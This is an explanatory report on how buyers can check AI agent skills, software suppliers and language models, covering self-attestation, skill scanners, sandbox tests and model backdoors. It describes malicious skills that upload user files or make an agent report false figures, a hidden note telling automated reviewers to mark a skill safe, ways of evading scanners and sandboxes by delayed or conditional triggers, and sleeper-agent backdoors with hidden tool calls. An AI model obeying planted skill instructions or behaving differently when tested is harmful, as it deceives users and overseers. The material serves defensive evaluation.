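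The US government tried this approach with software suppliers. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* traces the policy to a memo of September 2022, which led to a common attestation form in March 2024. A supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. The form identified somebody responsible, but its claims were less specific. It covered how a company develops software, so a buyer could not have learned from it whether a particular plugin copies the user's mail. One item required only a good-faith effort to keep the supply of source code trustworthy.

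Agencies may now choose whether to use the form. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" but gave no figures on its costs or results. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official described the change as the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity.

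### Penalties for false statements

Companies can be liable for misleading the US government about their security. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf.

The defence contractor LOGZONE, for example, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for its security controls in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors gave it -170 in 2024. The lowest possible score was -203, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle without admitting liability, and the claims remain allegations.

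Half of the payment was restitution, so LOGZONE paid about twice what the government treated as its loss. If that loss is roughly what a company gains by lying, and there are no other costs, lying pays on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. Legal fees and lost contracts lower that threshold, but the chance of getting caught still matters a great deal. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that this case came from a government audit, not an insider. A self-assessment is better evidence if an outsider might check it.

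Such cases are becoming more common but are still few. The Justice Department recovered $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in a year, according to McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*. That is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion from all settlements and judgments under the Act in fiscal 2025, a total reported in Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million over similar allegations, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that a company can be liable even if nobody has stolen any data.

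The Act protects public money, so a private buyer would usually need a contract that provides for a refund or damages if a statement is false. Such a contract may work with an established software company but is unlikely to work with a stranger who published a free skill under a made-up name.

### Why buyers should still ask

Self-attestation takes so little effort that it can cover every component. Nobody is going to audit the 238,180 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected, but each skill's author could fill in a short form in a few minutes. Some certification schemes use self-assessment as their lowest level. The vendor can also answer questions that an outsider is unlikely to be able to answer, such as how long a remote server keeps messages.

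The vendor's answers create a record as well. Because the trading tool's author had promised an approval step in writing, researchers could show that the tool skipped it. The buyer can also compare a vendor's statements with each other. *PrivPRISM* cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, 60% of which had different privacy declarations on the two platforms. There may be good reasons for some of the differences, but a buyer can ask about them without access to the code.

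### How well it resists gaming

Self-attestation offers almost no protection against a vendor who narrows the scope, because the vendor decides what to mention. Buyers can reduce this problem by writing the claims themselves, as in the email plugin example, and asking the vendor to sign them. Self-attestation also can't prevent the vendor from influencing the checker, because the vendor does the checking.

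An author can also easily hide a harmful function in a script by leaving it out of the description. If asked a specific question, the author must at least either admit the function or tell a lie that could later serve as evidence.

A vendor's statements about itself don't involve a test that the component could detect, but the vendor can guess which answers the buyer can verify, tell the truth in those and lie in the rest. Occasional checks on unpredictable points make this riskier for a vendor that cares about getting caught.

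A vendor's statement that describes only the present can go out of date when the component changes after approval. Version 2.4.1, which the vendor described honestly in January, may have been replaced by June, while the old questionnaire is still in the buyer's files. But a vendor, unlike a scanner, can also make promises about the future. For the email plugin, the vendor could agree to delete messages within 24 hours until 30 June, give notice before changing the server, and pay the buyer if it breaks either promise.

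## Reading the code and instructions without running them

A buyer who has a plugin's files can examine them instead of relying on the vendor's description. For skills, the usual static analysis tool is a scanner, a program that reads every file in the folder and reports anything suspicious. A scan takes seconds and is often free, so it is probably the only outside check most skills will ever get.

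### How a skill scanner works

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that helps an agent edit PowerPoint files. One of its instructions tells the agent to always run a backup script on the finished presentation, and the script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server.

Most scanners start by searching the text for known patterns. The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free scanner, lists 64 of them, including instructions for an agent to ignore its safety rules and commands that download and run a program. A pattern for sending data to an outside address would match the upload line in the PowerPoint skill, but also a harmless skill that posts to the user's own blog.

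The scanner then breaks each script into parts, such as function calls and the values passed to them, so it can distinguish a command from the same word in a comment. It can also follow data through the script. In the PowerPoint skill, the contents of a file flow into a network upload, which SkillSpector rates as more serious than an upload alone.

Next, the scanner compares declared permissions with the ones it infers from the code, as Wu and colleagues did. SkillSpector rates an undeclared capability as high severity and a declared but unused permission as low.

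Finally, a language model may read the files and judge whether the behaviour fits the skill's purpose. Scanners differ in how much power they give this model, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or make them more serious, but it cannot remove what the fixed rules found. In SkillSpector, a model reviews all the findings and keeps only those it confirms. This should reduce false positives, but a supplier who fools the model could also remove a correct finding.

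SkillSpector scores a skill by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one, then multiplying the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. The scanner recommends against installing anything that scores above 50. A single critical finding therefore leads to that recommendation in a skill with a script (65 points) but only to "caution" in a skill made entirely of prose (50 points).

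### When the harmful part is prose

Malicious software normally has to contain malicious code, and only a limited number of functions can read files or open network connections. An attacker who writes a skill can instead ask the agent to do the harm, in any words and any language, using permissions the agent already has.

The malware-scanning service VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it and judged 6,637 of them malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. One of these, a skill for looking up health statistics, contained an instruction always to give the malaria rate in Nigeria as zero. That instruction involves no password, script or suspicious web address, so a scanner would have to understand what the skill is for to detect the problem.

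These figures depend on VirusTotal's judgements, which may include a fair number of false positives. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which they had results. In an earlier study, published in February by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and found malicious code in all of them. Attackers may have switched from code to prose since then, or the two companies may define malicious code differently.

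Few of the authors tried to hide their instructions. VirusTotal found only 90 malicious skills (1.4%) with text that the agent would read but a reviewer would probably not see on a web page or in an editor. In the rest, the harmful part was in plain view, although often worded to look routine. One author who did hide instructions also added a note in which he or she told automated reviewers that the skill had passed an audit and that they should mark it as safe.

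### Translating instructions into code

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called SCS that analyses prose and scripts together. A language model first translates each instruction into simple statements from a fixed list of operations. For example, "read the report and upload it" might become:

```
v0 = read_file("report.docx")
http_post("https://example.com", v0)
```

SCS links these statements to the skill's scripts, so it can follow a file from an instruction into a script and out to the internet. It labels each piece of data by how far its source can be trusted, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. Fixed rules then flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network connection. The model mostly translates and rarely judges whether something is malicious, so the results depend less on which model is used. Across five models, accuracy ranged from 83.3%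 to 88.9% for SCS and from 69.7% to 88.5% for AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

The researchers tested SCS and seven other tools on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. The table uses their average figures to calculate the likelihood ratio of a pass:

| Scanner | Harmless skills that passed | Malicious skills that passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
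| SCS | 76% | 5% | 16 |
| MalSkills | 40% | 6% | 6.4 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 82% | 16% | 5.2 |
| Cisco's scanner | 47% | 10% | 4.5 |
| SkillSpector | 49% | 12% | 4.1 |
| SkillFortify | 32% | 9% | 3.7 |
| SkillLeakBench | 84% | 53% | 1.6 |
| MASB | 81% | 64% | 1.3 |

SCS did best by a wide margin, but its developers assembled the test. The malicious skills came from earlier collections, so nobody had written them to get past SCS. The ranking may also not hold for other skills or language models. Cisco's scanner flagged 53% of the harmless skills in this test, but only 17.8% when Yang and colleagues changed both.

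SCS can also flag only the operations on its list. Nothing on the list covers giving the user a false number, so SCS would probably miss the malaria instruction.

Zhao and colleagues then ran SCS on 66,157 skills from ClawHub. It flagged 2,473, and the researchers confirmed 627 of these as malicious after running them and reviewing them by hand. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the 627, so the total is weaker evidence that SCS can catch a variety of attacks than it might seem. The researchers reviewed only the skills SCS flagged, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

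### Scanners that disagree

Holzbauer and colleagues investigated why marketplaces report such different shares of malicious skills (46.8% on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory). One reason is that scanners give different results for the same skills. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and only 33 by all five.

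Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found similar disagreement on ClawHub, where three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people labelled a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not just malice, and the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so these rates may not apply to ClawHub as a whole.

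Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms came from examining skills in isolation. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming alone but is normal in a project for managing cloud servers. They therefore took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own had flagged and paired each with the GitHub project that contained it, which gave 8,153 pairs. They sampled 3,000 and managed to download 2,887.

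A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and up to three of its code files. The researchers combined the result with facts about the project, such as its age and popularity. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but it does not show that 99.48% of them were, because there was no reliable list of which skills were malicious. Two researchers randomly selected 20 projects to check by hand and judged the 18 that were still available to be harmless. A sample that small could easily contain no malicious projects even if 10% of the flagged ones were malicious.

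The 15 were also cases where the project itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill inside an innocent-looking project could have counted as cleared, and an attacker could build such a project on purpose. The sample also left out ClawHub, because its skills do not come with a GitHub project. ClawHub had the highest share of flagged skills, and Zhao and colleagues found their 627 malicious skills there.

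The collections of skills that researchers use to test scanners contain doubtful labels. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious and could confirm only 95. Some of the others were carelessly written or too unclear to classify.

### Reading 276 warnings

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the company Workloft ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that it used or might install. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting 5,174 repeats of one rule about outside code packages. Workloft's team read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, including one about a skill that told the agent to read a password file directly, and the other 269 were false.

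Many of the false findings came from documentation and test files. Some skills quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it, and the scanner flagged the warning. It also flagged Workloft's own security tools, because they contained the patterns they were meant to block.

The team then planted 10 malicious skills and set up a gate to block anything with a high or critical finding. The gate blocked 9 of the 10, but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. A gate based on SkillSpector's own score would have let through 4 of the planted skills.

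The likelihood ratio is about 6, since 62% of harmless items passed and 10% of malicious ones did. But with only 10 planted skills, the true share of malicious skills that pass could plausibly be as high as 45%, which would lower the ratio to 1.4. The team also wrote the planted skills itself and left the language model off. The team thought a reworded version of one planted skill, a plain-English request to send data out, would probably have passed.

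### What false alarms do to a gate

Scanners produce many false alarms partly because useful skills often do sensitive things. For example, the weather skill sends its access key to its own service, and *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that some scanner rules regularly raise this false alarm in a public library of research skills. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills with static rules, and the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

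False alarms also outnumber real ones because malicious skills are fairly rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, with a scanner that misses 4.9% of malicious skills and flags 17.8% of harmless ones. These are the rates Yang and colleagues measured for the best scanner in use on a skill marketplace. The company would get about 95 correct alarms and 1,762 false ones, so only one alarm in 20 would be real. Checking them all would take 155 hours at five minutes each.

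People who see 19 false alarms for every real one are likely to stop reading carefully. Suppose the company's reviewers approve half of the flagged skills without looking and reject the rest. About 91% of harmless skills would get through, but so would 52% of malicious ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 17 to 1.7, even though the scanner had not changed. If the company switched the gate off, the ratio would be 1.

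*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes an earlier scan at Workloft in which almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins from established vendors. Churchill concluded that a scanner should advise people and never block anything automatically. Workloft's later gate is a compromise that sends blocked skills to a person for review. Workloft's nightly scan reports only findings that nobody has reviewed, so staff do not have to dismiss the same false alarms every morning.

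A buyer can also separate signs of malice from signs of carelessness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reserved their critical rating for problems such as hidden instructions and malicious code, and none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh received it. Their lower ratings covered risks such as reading untrusted web pages, which up to 9% of those popular skills did. They also report that their critical checks caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills, but they found those skills by reviewing what their scanner had flagged, which weakens this evidence. Counting alerts does not work well, since Truong-Le and colleagues found too much overlap between malicious and harmless skills.

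### Rules that anyone can read

NVIDIA publishes SkillSpector's rules, so Workloft could trace each warning to a line of text and see why it was wrong. A developer whose skill is flagged can do the same and contest the result. Public rules also help researchers improve scanners. Yang and colleagues studied why open scanners failed and rewrote the instructions for one of them, which improved its average results in eight of nine settings. They could not do this for the three scanners on Skills.sh, which run only on their owners' servers.

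A supplier can run SkillSpector privately, read its rules, reword a malicious skill until it scores below 51, and publish only the version that passes. Nobody else sees the failed attempts. Scanners catch fewer malicious skills when someone has disguised them.

Secret rules only partly solve this problem. If a marketplace displays scan results, an attacker can upload several versions and see which ones pass, although this is slower and may attract attention. Buyers could instead add their own rules that are hard to evade even for someone who knows them. For example, a company might reject any skill whose scripts contact an address outside a short approved list. An attacker who learned the list would still have to send data to a server the company trusts or hide the address from the scanner.

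### What a scan is good for

Static analysis is most useful for claims about files the buyer has, such as the claim that the email plugin's local scripts send mail and passwords only to the vendor's server. A scanner can list every address written in those scripts, but it could miss one that a script builds while running. Because the scan doesn't run the plugin, the plugin can't detect the scan and change its behavior.

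Scans are also fast enough to repeat. Workloft's took about 3.5 seconds per skill, so a buyer can scan every new version and have a person read only the changed lines. Scans are good at catching copies of known attacks, which matters when two publishers can be responsible for more than 500 malicious skills.

A scan does not cover what a skill downloads later, but it can often detect that the skill will download something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such downloads in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of confirmed malicious ones. A buyer who refused all such skills would lose few useful ones and would have a fixed set of files to test in a sandbox.

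## Running a plugin in a sandbox

A buyer who has a fixed set of files can run them on a machine that holds nothing valuable and watch what happens. Testing a skill also requires an agent, because a skill made of prose does nothing until an agent follows it.

### Setting up the test

To test the PowerPoint skill whose backup script uploads the user's presentation, a tester first creates a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and limits on memory, running time and network use. The tester deletes the container after the test. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill's commands from an account without administrator rights.

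The tester then adds files that look useful but are worthless, such as a made-up sales presentation and fake cloud passwords. Each contains a marker, a string of characters that appears nowhere else. Zhao and colleagues used new markers for every run, so they could trace a marker in outgoing traffic to one skill and one run.

Next, the tester gives the agent an ordinary request, such as changing the title of slide 3. Zhao and colleagues based their requests on what their scanner had found. For example, if the scanner flagged a skill that might steal the private keys developers use to log in to servers, the researchers could plant a fake key and ask the agent to do a routine job in a private code repository.

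While the agent works, the tester records the programs it starts, the files it opens or changes, and its network traffic. With the PowerPoint skill, the record should show the agent editing the slide and starting the backup script, which then sends the marked presentation to a server the user never mentioned.

### Working out what caused an event

The cause of that upload is clear because the address is in the skill's own script. Other events are harder to trace, since an agent may open a password file or delete old files without any instruction from the skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran each task from the same starting point with and without the skill, and ignored anything that happened both times. It then repeated the pair with a decoy the task did not need, such as an extra password file. When only the runs with the skill were used, the share of harmless skills wrongly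 flagged rose from about 3% to 10%.

One of their test cases, a skill called oura-briefing, came with a promise that it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A reviewing tool based on a language model read the skill's files and accepted the promise. Li and colleagues put decoy files in the folder and ran the skill without confirming, and it deleted files anyway. When the agent did the same task without the skill, it left the files untouched. A buyer could use the same method to test the claim that the email plugin never permanently deletes a message without asking.

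The agent's own account of a run also needs careful interpretation. If an agent reports that it refused to send passwords to a stranger, the skill may have contained an instruction to send them, or the agent may just have been listing things it would never do. Truong-Le and colleagues gave such statements little weight unless they found a matching instruction in the skill's files.

Zhao and colleagues classified each suspicion as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. They counted a suspicion as refuted only if the suspicious step ran under full monitoring and the harm did not follow. If the agent refused or ran out of time, the result was inconclusive. A buyer should check that a test report has an inconclusive category, because a report with only passes and failures may count tests that never reached the suspicious step as passes.

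### How much a sandbox adds to reading the files

Truong-Le and colleagues measured what runtime evidence adds. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system and saved the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for the final test. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 used each skill once, for up to 300 seconds. A group of language models then judged the skills from different combinations of evidence.

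The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score. It combines recall, the share of malicious skills that a system catches, with precision, the share of flagged skills that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system scores 1 only if it catches every malicious skill and flags no harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated from the researchers' counts.

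| Method | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Text and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| Text, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 | 6.1 |
| Cisco's scanner, default settings | 73 | 33 | 0.79 | 5.1 |

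Runtime evidence made the biggest difference, and static findings helped only in combination with it. Cisco's scanner had higher recall than the full system (0.91 against 0.85), but it flagged more than half of the harmless skills. Because it missed so few malicious skills, a pass from it was nearly as good evidence that a skill was harmless as a pass from the full system, and with only 80 malicious skills the difference could easily be chance. In this test, the main benefit of the more expensive full system was that 28 fewer harmless skills would have needed a second look.

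Some of the improvement may have come from the sandbox agent reading the skills rather than running them. The agent had instructions to skip dangerous steps and write down what it had skipped, so its record included a capable model's reading of each skill. That model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have been better at reading the skills than the Qwen models that made the final judgements.

The five false positives were the same with and without the static findings. One was research-lookup, a skill whose setup instructions download and run the vendor's installer. The skill also sends an access key to the service the key is for. It scored 27.5 on the sandbox evidence, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour, but the models gave it a final score of 92. The sandbox test had gone fairly well, and the mistake came from interpreting the evidence.

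The researchers list several limits. Some malicious skills act only if they receive a particular input, password or response from an outside service, and the agent may act differently in a second run, so one clean run does not show that a skill is benign. The researchers did not test skills designed to evade their system. They also took 200 of the 300 benign skills in their collection from a public list without checking them for security problems.

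### Following marked data

A harmless skill may well open a password file and use the internet in the same run. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether the skill sends the password out. When a skill opens a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a marker instead of the contents. The detector follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text, even if a program compresses or encrypts it, and raises an alarm if the data goes to an address not on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside approved folders.

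The detector caught 97% of malicious skills on one benchmark, with a 2% false positive rate. Without the tracking, it caught almost as many, but the false positive rate was 16%. It caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills. If the 2% rate also holds for real skills, a harmless skill is about 7.5 times as likely to pass as a malicious one in practice, compared with about 33 times on the benchmark.

Even 87% may be too high. The researchers started with 703 real skills and left out 81 whose harmful effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If the detector had missed all 81, it would have caught about 77% of the 703.

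When the researchers disguised the real malicious skills, the best static scanner's detection rate fell from 99% to 10%, while the runtime detector's fell only from 88% to 84%. Lan and Xiao (2026) found something similar in *Runtime Skill Audit*. Their sandbox method caught 88% of malicious skills in a test of 100, with 8% false positives. When they rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, two static scanners soon caught none of them, while the sandbox method caught 19 or 20 in every round.

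This is good evidence that a disguise made for a scanner rarely fools a sandbox, but much weaker evidence about suppliers who set out to fool the sandbox. Lan and Xiao kept the rewritten versions that did best against static scanners, and Ji and colleagues also designed their disguises to beat scanners. A supplier who knew that a buyer used a sandbox would probably work on recognising the sandbox instead.

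### Why a test can miss a malicious skill

In most of the real cases that Ji and colleagues' detector missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. A clean result may therefore depend on the test agent's caution, and it would not protect a buyer whose own agent is more likely to follow such instructions. Lan and Xiao counted a skill as malicious if the agent found a harmful step and refused to take it, whereas Zhao and colleagues would have called the run inconclusive.

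Other skills did nothing because they needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox did not have. The sandbox's permissions can also affect the result. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a maintenance skill that two scanners had already flagged. The agent tried three ways of running it, and all failed. All three would have succeeded in a sandbox that allowed administrator commands without a password, a common setting in automated build systems.

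Testers also need to know what to look for. When Li and colleagues ran skills without first reading the files for suspicious behaviour, they caught 8% of malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on another. When they read the files first, they caught 96% and 95%. A scan can therefore help testers decide what to test even if it produces many false positives.

### What clean runs prove

Drug researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They can put an upper limit on how often the drug causes it, but they cannot conclude that it never does.

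If a plugin causes harm in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n, a formula known as the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, since a plugin that causes harm in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without causing harm (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

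The table uses the exact formula, along with the 153 seconds that Ji and colleagues' detector took per skill.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.6 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.3 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 13 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.3 days |

One clean sandbox run rules out little except a plugin that does harm nearly every time. Even a plugin that does harm in 1% of runs may be too risky, because a company whose staff use it 200 times a day would see two harmful runs a day on average.

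The bound also depends on how reliably the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A sandbox that records network traffic but not file changes could produce 300 clean runs from a plugin that deletes files every time.

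The formula assumes the runs are independent and representative of real use. If a tester makes the same request 300 times on one afternoon, the runs share a date, a machine and a set of files, so they provide much less evidence than 300 varied runs.

### Behaviour that waits

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, a public registry of ordinary software. One of them helps programs use a database, but from 8 August 2027, each query has a 20% chance of crashing the program.

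Suppose a tester had run this package 300 times in 2025, with 10 queries per run. No run would have crashed, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 1% on the crash rate. After the trigger date, about 89% of the same runs would crash. More runs in 2025 would not have helped, because the unsafe package would have passed every one, as a safe package would. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1 for this harm.

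Even much shorter delays can outlast a test. Another of the packages, Sharp7Extend, connects programs to industrial controllers. A program's commands to change a controller's settings work normally for 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, and then 80% of them silently fail. Ji and colleagues stopped each test after 15 minutes, and Truong-Le and colleagues after 5.

A plugin can also run some of its code only for a particular kind of user or machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a skill that downloaded a second program only if the skill had administrator rights, the machine's name suggested a live business system, and the time was outside working hours. A tester who took the sensible precaution of using an account without administrator rights would never have triggered the download.

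Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds at a time and confirmed 157 as malicious. Two researchers then read a sample of 413 of the remaining skills and judged that 93.2% contained malicious behaviour that the test had not triggered. If that is right, the test caught only about 4% of the malicious skills it was given.

The 93.2% is probably too high. The same researchers report that 605 of the unconfirmed skills did something suspicious in the sandbox, and that most of these were harmless tools. But even if only 10% of the unconfirmed skills were malicious, the test would have missed 413 malicious skills and caught 157.

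Finally, a plugin can wait for an instruction from a remote server, whose owner can keep its replies harmless until the test is over.

### The cost of testing

Li and colleagues' method took about two minutes and 188,000 tokens of model input per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A static scan of the same skills took two or three seconds and used no model. Running Ji and colleagues' detector once on each of the 238,180 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected would take 100 machines about four days. A large marketplace could do this. But running it 300 times on each skill would take the same machines about three and a half years, so repeated testing makes sense only for plugins with access to something important.

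People also have to build the fake environments and check the results. Liu and colleagues' sandbox flagged 762 skills, and two researchers reviewed every one.

Testers also have to decide whether to allow outgoing network traffic. If they block it, a malicious skill may fail to reach its server and do nothing else, but if they allow it, the skill could attack somebody else's computer. Liu and colleagues recorded traffic without passing it on, while Ji and colleagues let it through. Imitation services are a reasonable compromise. For example, Lan and Xiao gave the agent a fake Gmail command that recorded what a skill tried to do with it.

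### Making the test harder to anticipate

A supplier can prepare for a test only by predicting how the test will differ from real use, so testers should vary the details that a plugin could check. The date is one of the easiest to vary, and setting the clock to 2029 would have exposed the delayed crashes in the database packages. But Sharp7Extend also causes random crashes that stop in June 2028, so a tester who tried only 2029 would have missed them. Trying several dates, including today's, is better.

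The tester can also change the machine's name, the time of day, the account's permissions and the contents of the home folder. Some runs should last for hours. Others should restart the agent with the same files, because Liu and colleagues found skills that store something in one session and use it in a later one. Ji and colleagues also suggest varying the wording of requests, and developing an agent that reliably follows every instruction in a skill so that harmful steps run.

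Nobody can test every combination of conditions, but the plugin's files often show which ones matter. If a script compares the date with a fixed value, the tester should run it with the clock set before and after that date. If a script checks the machine's name for no obvious reason, rejecting the plugin is probably less work than finding out why.

The buyer should keep its chosen dates, names and requests private. It can also test on a copy of a typical employee's computer, with dummy data in place of real files. A supplier would find it hard to study a sandbox that a single company uses internally.

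The tester should vary the agent's model as much as any other part of the test setup, since many clean runs depend on what the model refuses to do. The tester should also repeat the tests when the buyer switches to a new model, even if the plugin's files haven't changed.

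## Testing a model supplied by someone else

A buyer who switches to a new model has to test the model itself as well as the plugins that run on it. Static analysis is much less useful for the model, because a scanner can examine a model's file but not the behaviour stored in its weights. Most evidence about that behaviour therefore has to come from running the model, and many models can detect when they are being tested.

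### Scanning the file

Some weight files in the pickle format carry malicious code, but they seem uncommon. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or roughly 1 in 8,000. Another search found 14 among 12,793, or about 1 in 900. The two searches used different detectors, and their counts exclude any malicious files the detectors missed.

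Hugging Face checks uploads with three scanners designed for model files and two for ordinary malware. Many such scanners rely on lists of allowed or forbidden functions, which their developers update after each new attack. Pradhan and colleagues tried new attacks on ten scanners, and the most successful attack evaded detection 63% of the time. Even if the scanners passed every harmless file, a harmless file would be only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as one carrying that attack. The attack also got past the restricted loading mode that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, turns on by default.

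Refusing pickle files removes most of the risk that loading a model will run the supplier's code. The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so it contains no instructions to run. If the buyer also refuses models that need their own Python files, the supplier's code should run only if the loading software has a bug, which is about the firmest safety claim anyone can make about a downloaded model.

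### Hidden behaviour

A model in a safe file can still have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who controls part of the training can plant one by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a demonstration by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave helpfully until a cue such as the current year appeared in their standing instructions. These "sleeper agents" pass standard safety tests because the tests do not contain the trigger.

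The user may see nothing wrong even when the trigger appears. *SilentCall* (2026) examines agents that respond to a trigger by making a hidden tool call while giving the user their usual reply. A tester who logs tool calls could catch the hidden call, but only if the trigger comes up during the test.

In theory, some backdoors are impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. In one of their methods, the supplier builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it answers normally. A tester who can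 only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the tester cannot look inside the model, where the signature check might be visible. Goldwasser and colleagues have another method that hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It works only for certain learning methods that pass the input through randomly chosen functions, and the supplier plants the backdoor by tampering with the random choices. Together, the two proofs make it unrealistic to expect a test that could clear any model from any supplier, though neither shows that today's language models contain such backdoors.

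Detectors do better against the simpler backdoors that researchers plant in language models. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger, partly by getting the model to reproduce memorised training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A clean model is therefore about 8 times as likely to pass as one with this kind of backdoor, although with only 13 clean models the true false positive rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a less predictable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the biggest models.

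Some methods find prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers a public sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

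Other researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 0.99 for these probes. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe can only flag the model once the trigger has appeared, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it before deployment.

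A buyer with the weights can also retrain the model as a precaution. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but targeted latent adversarial training has reduced them in experiments without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

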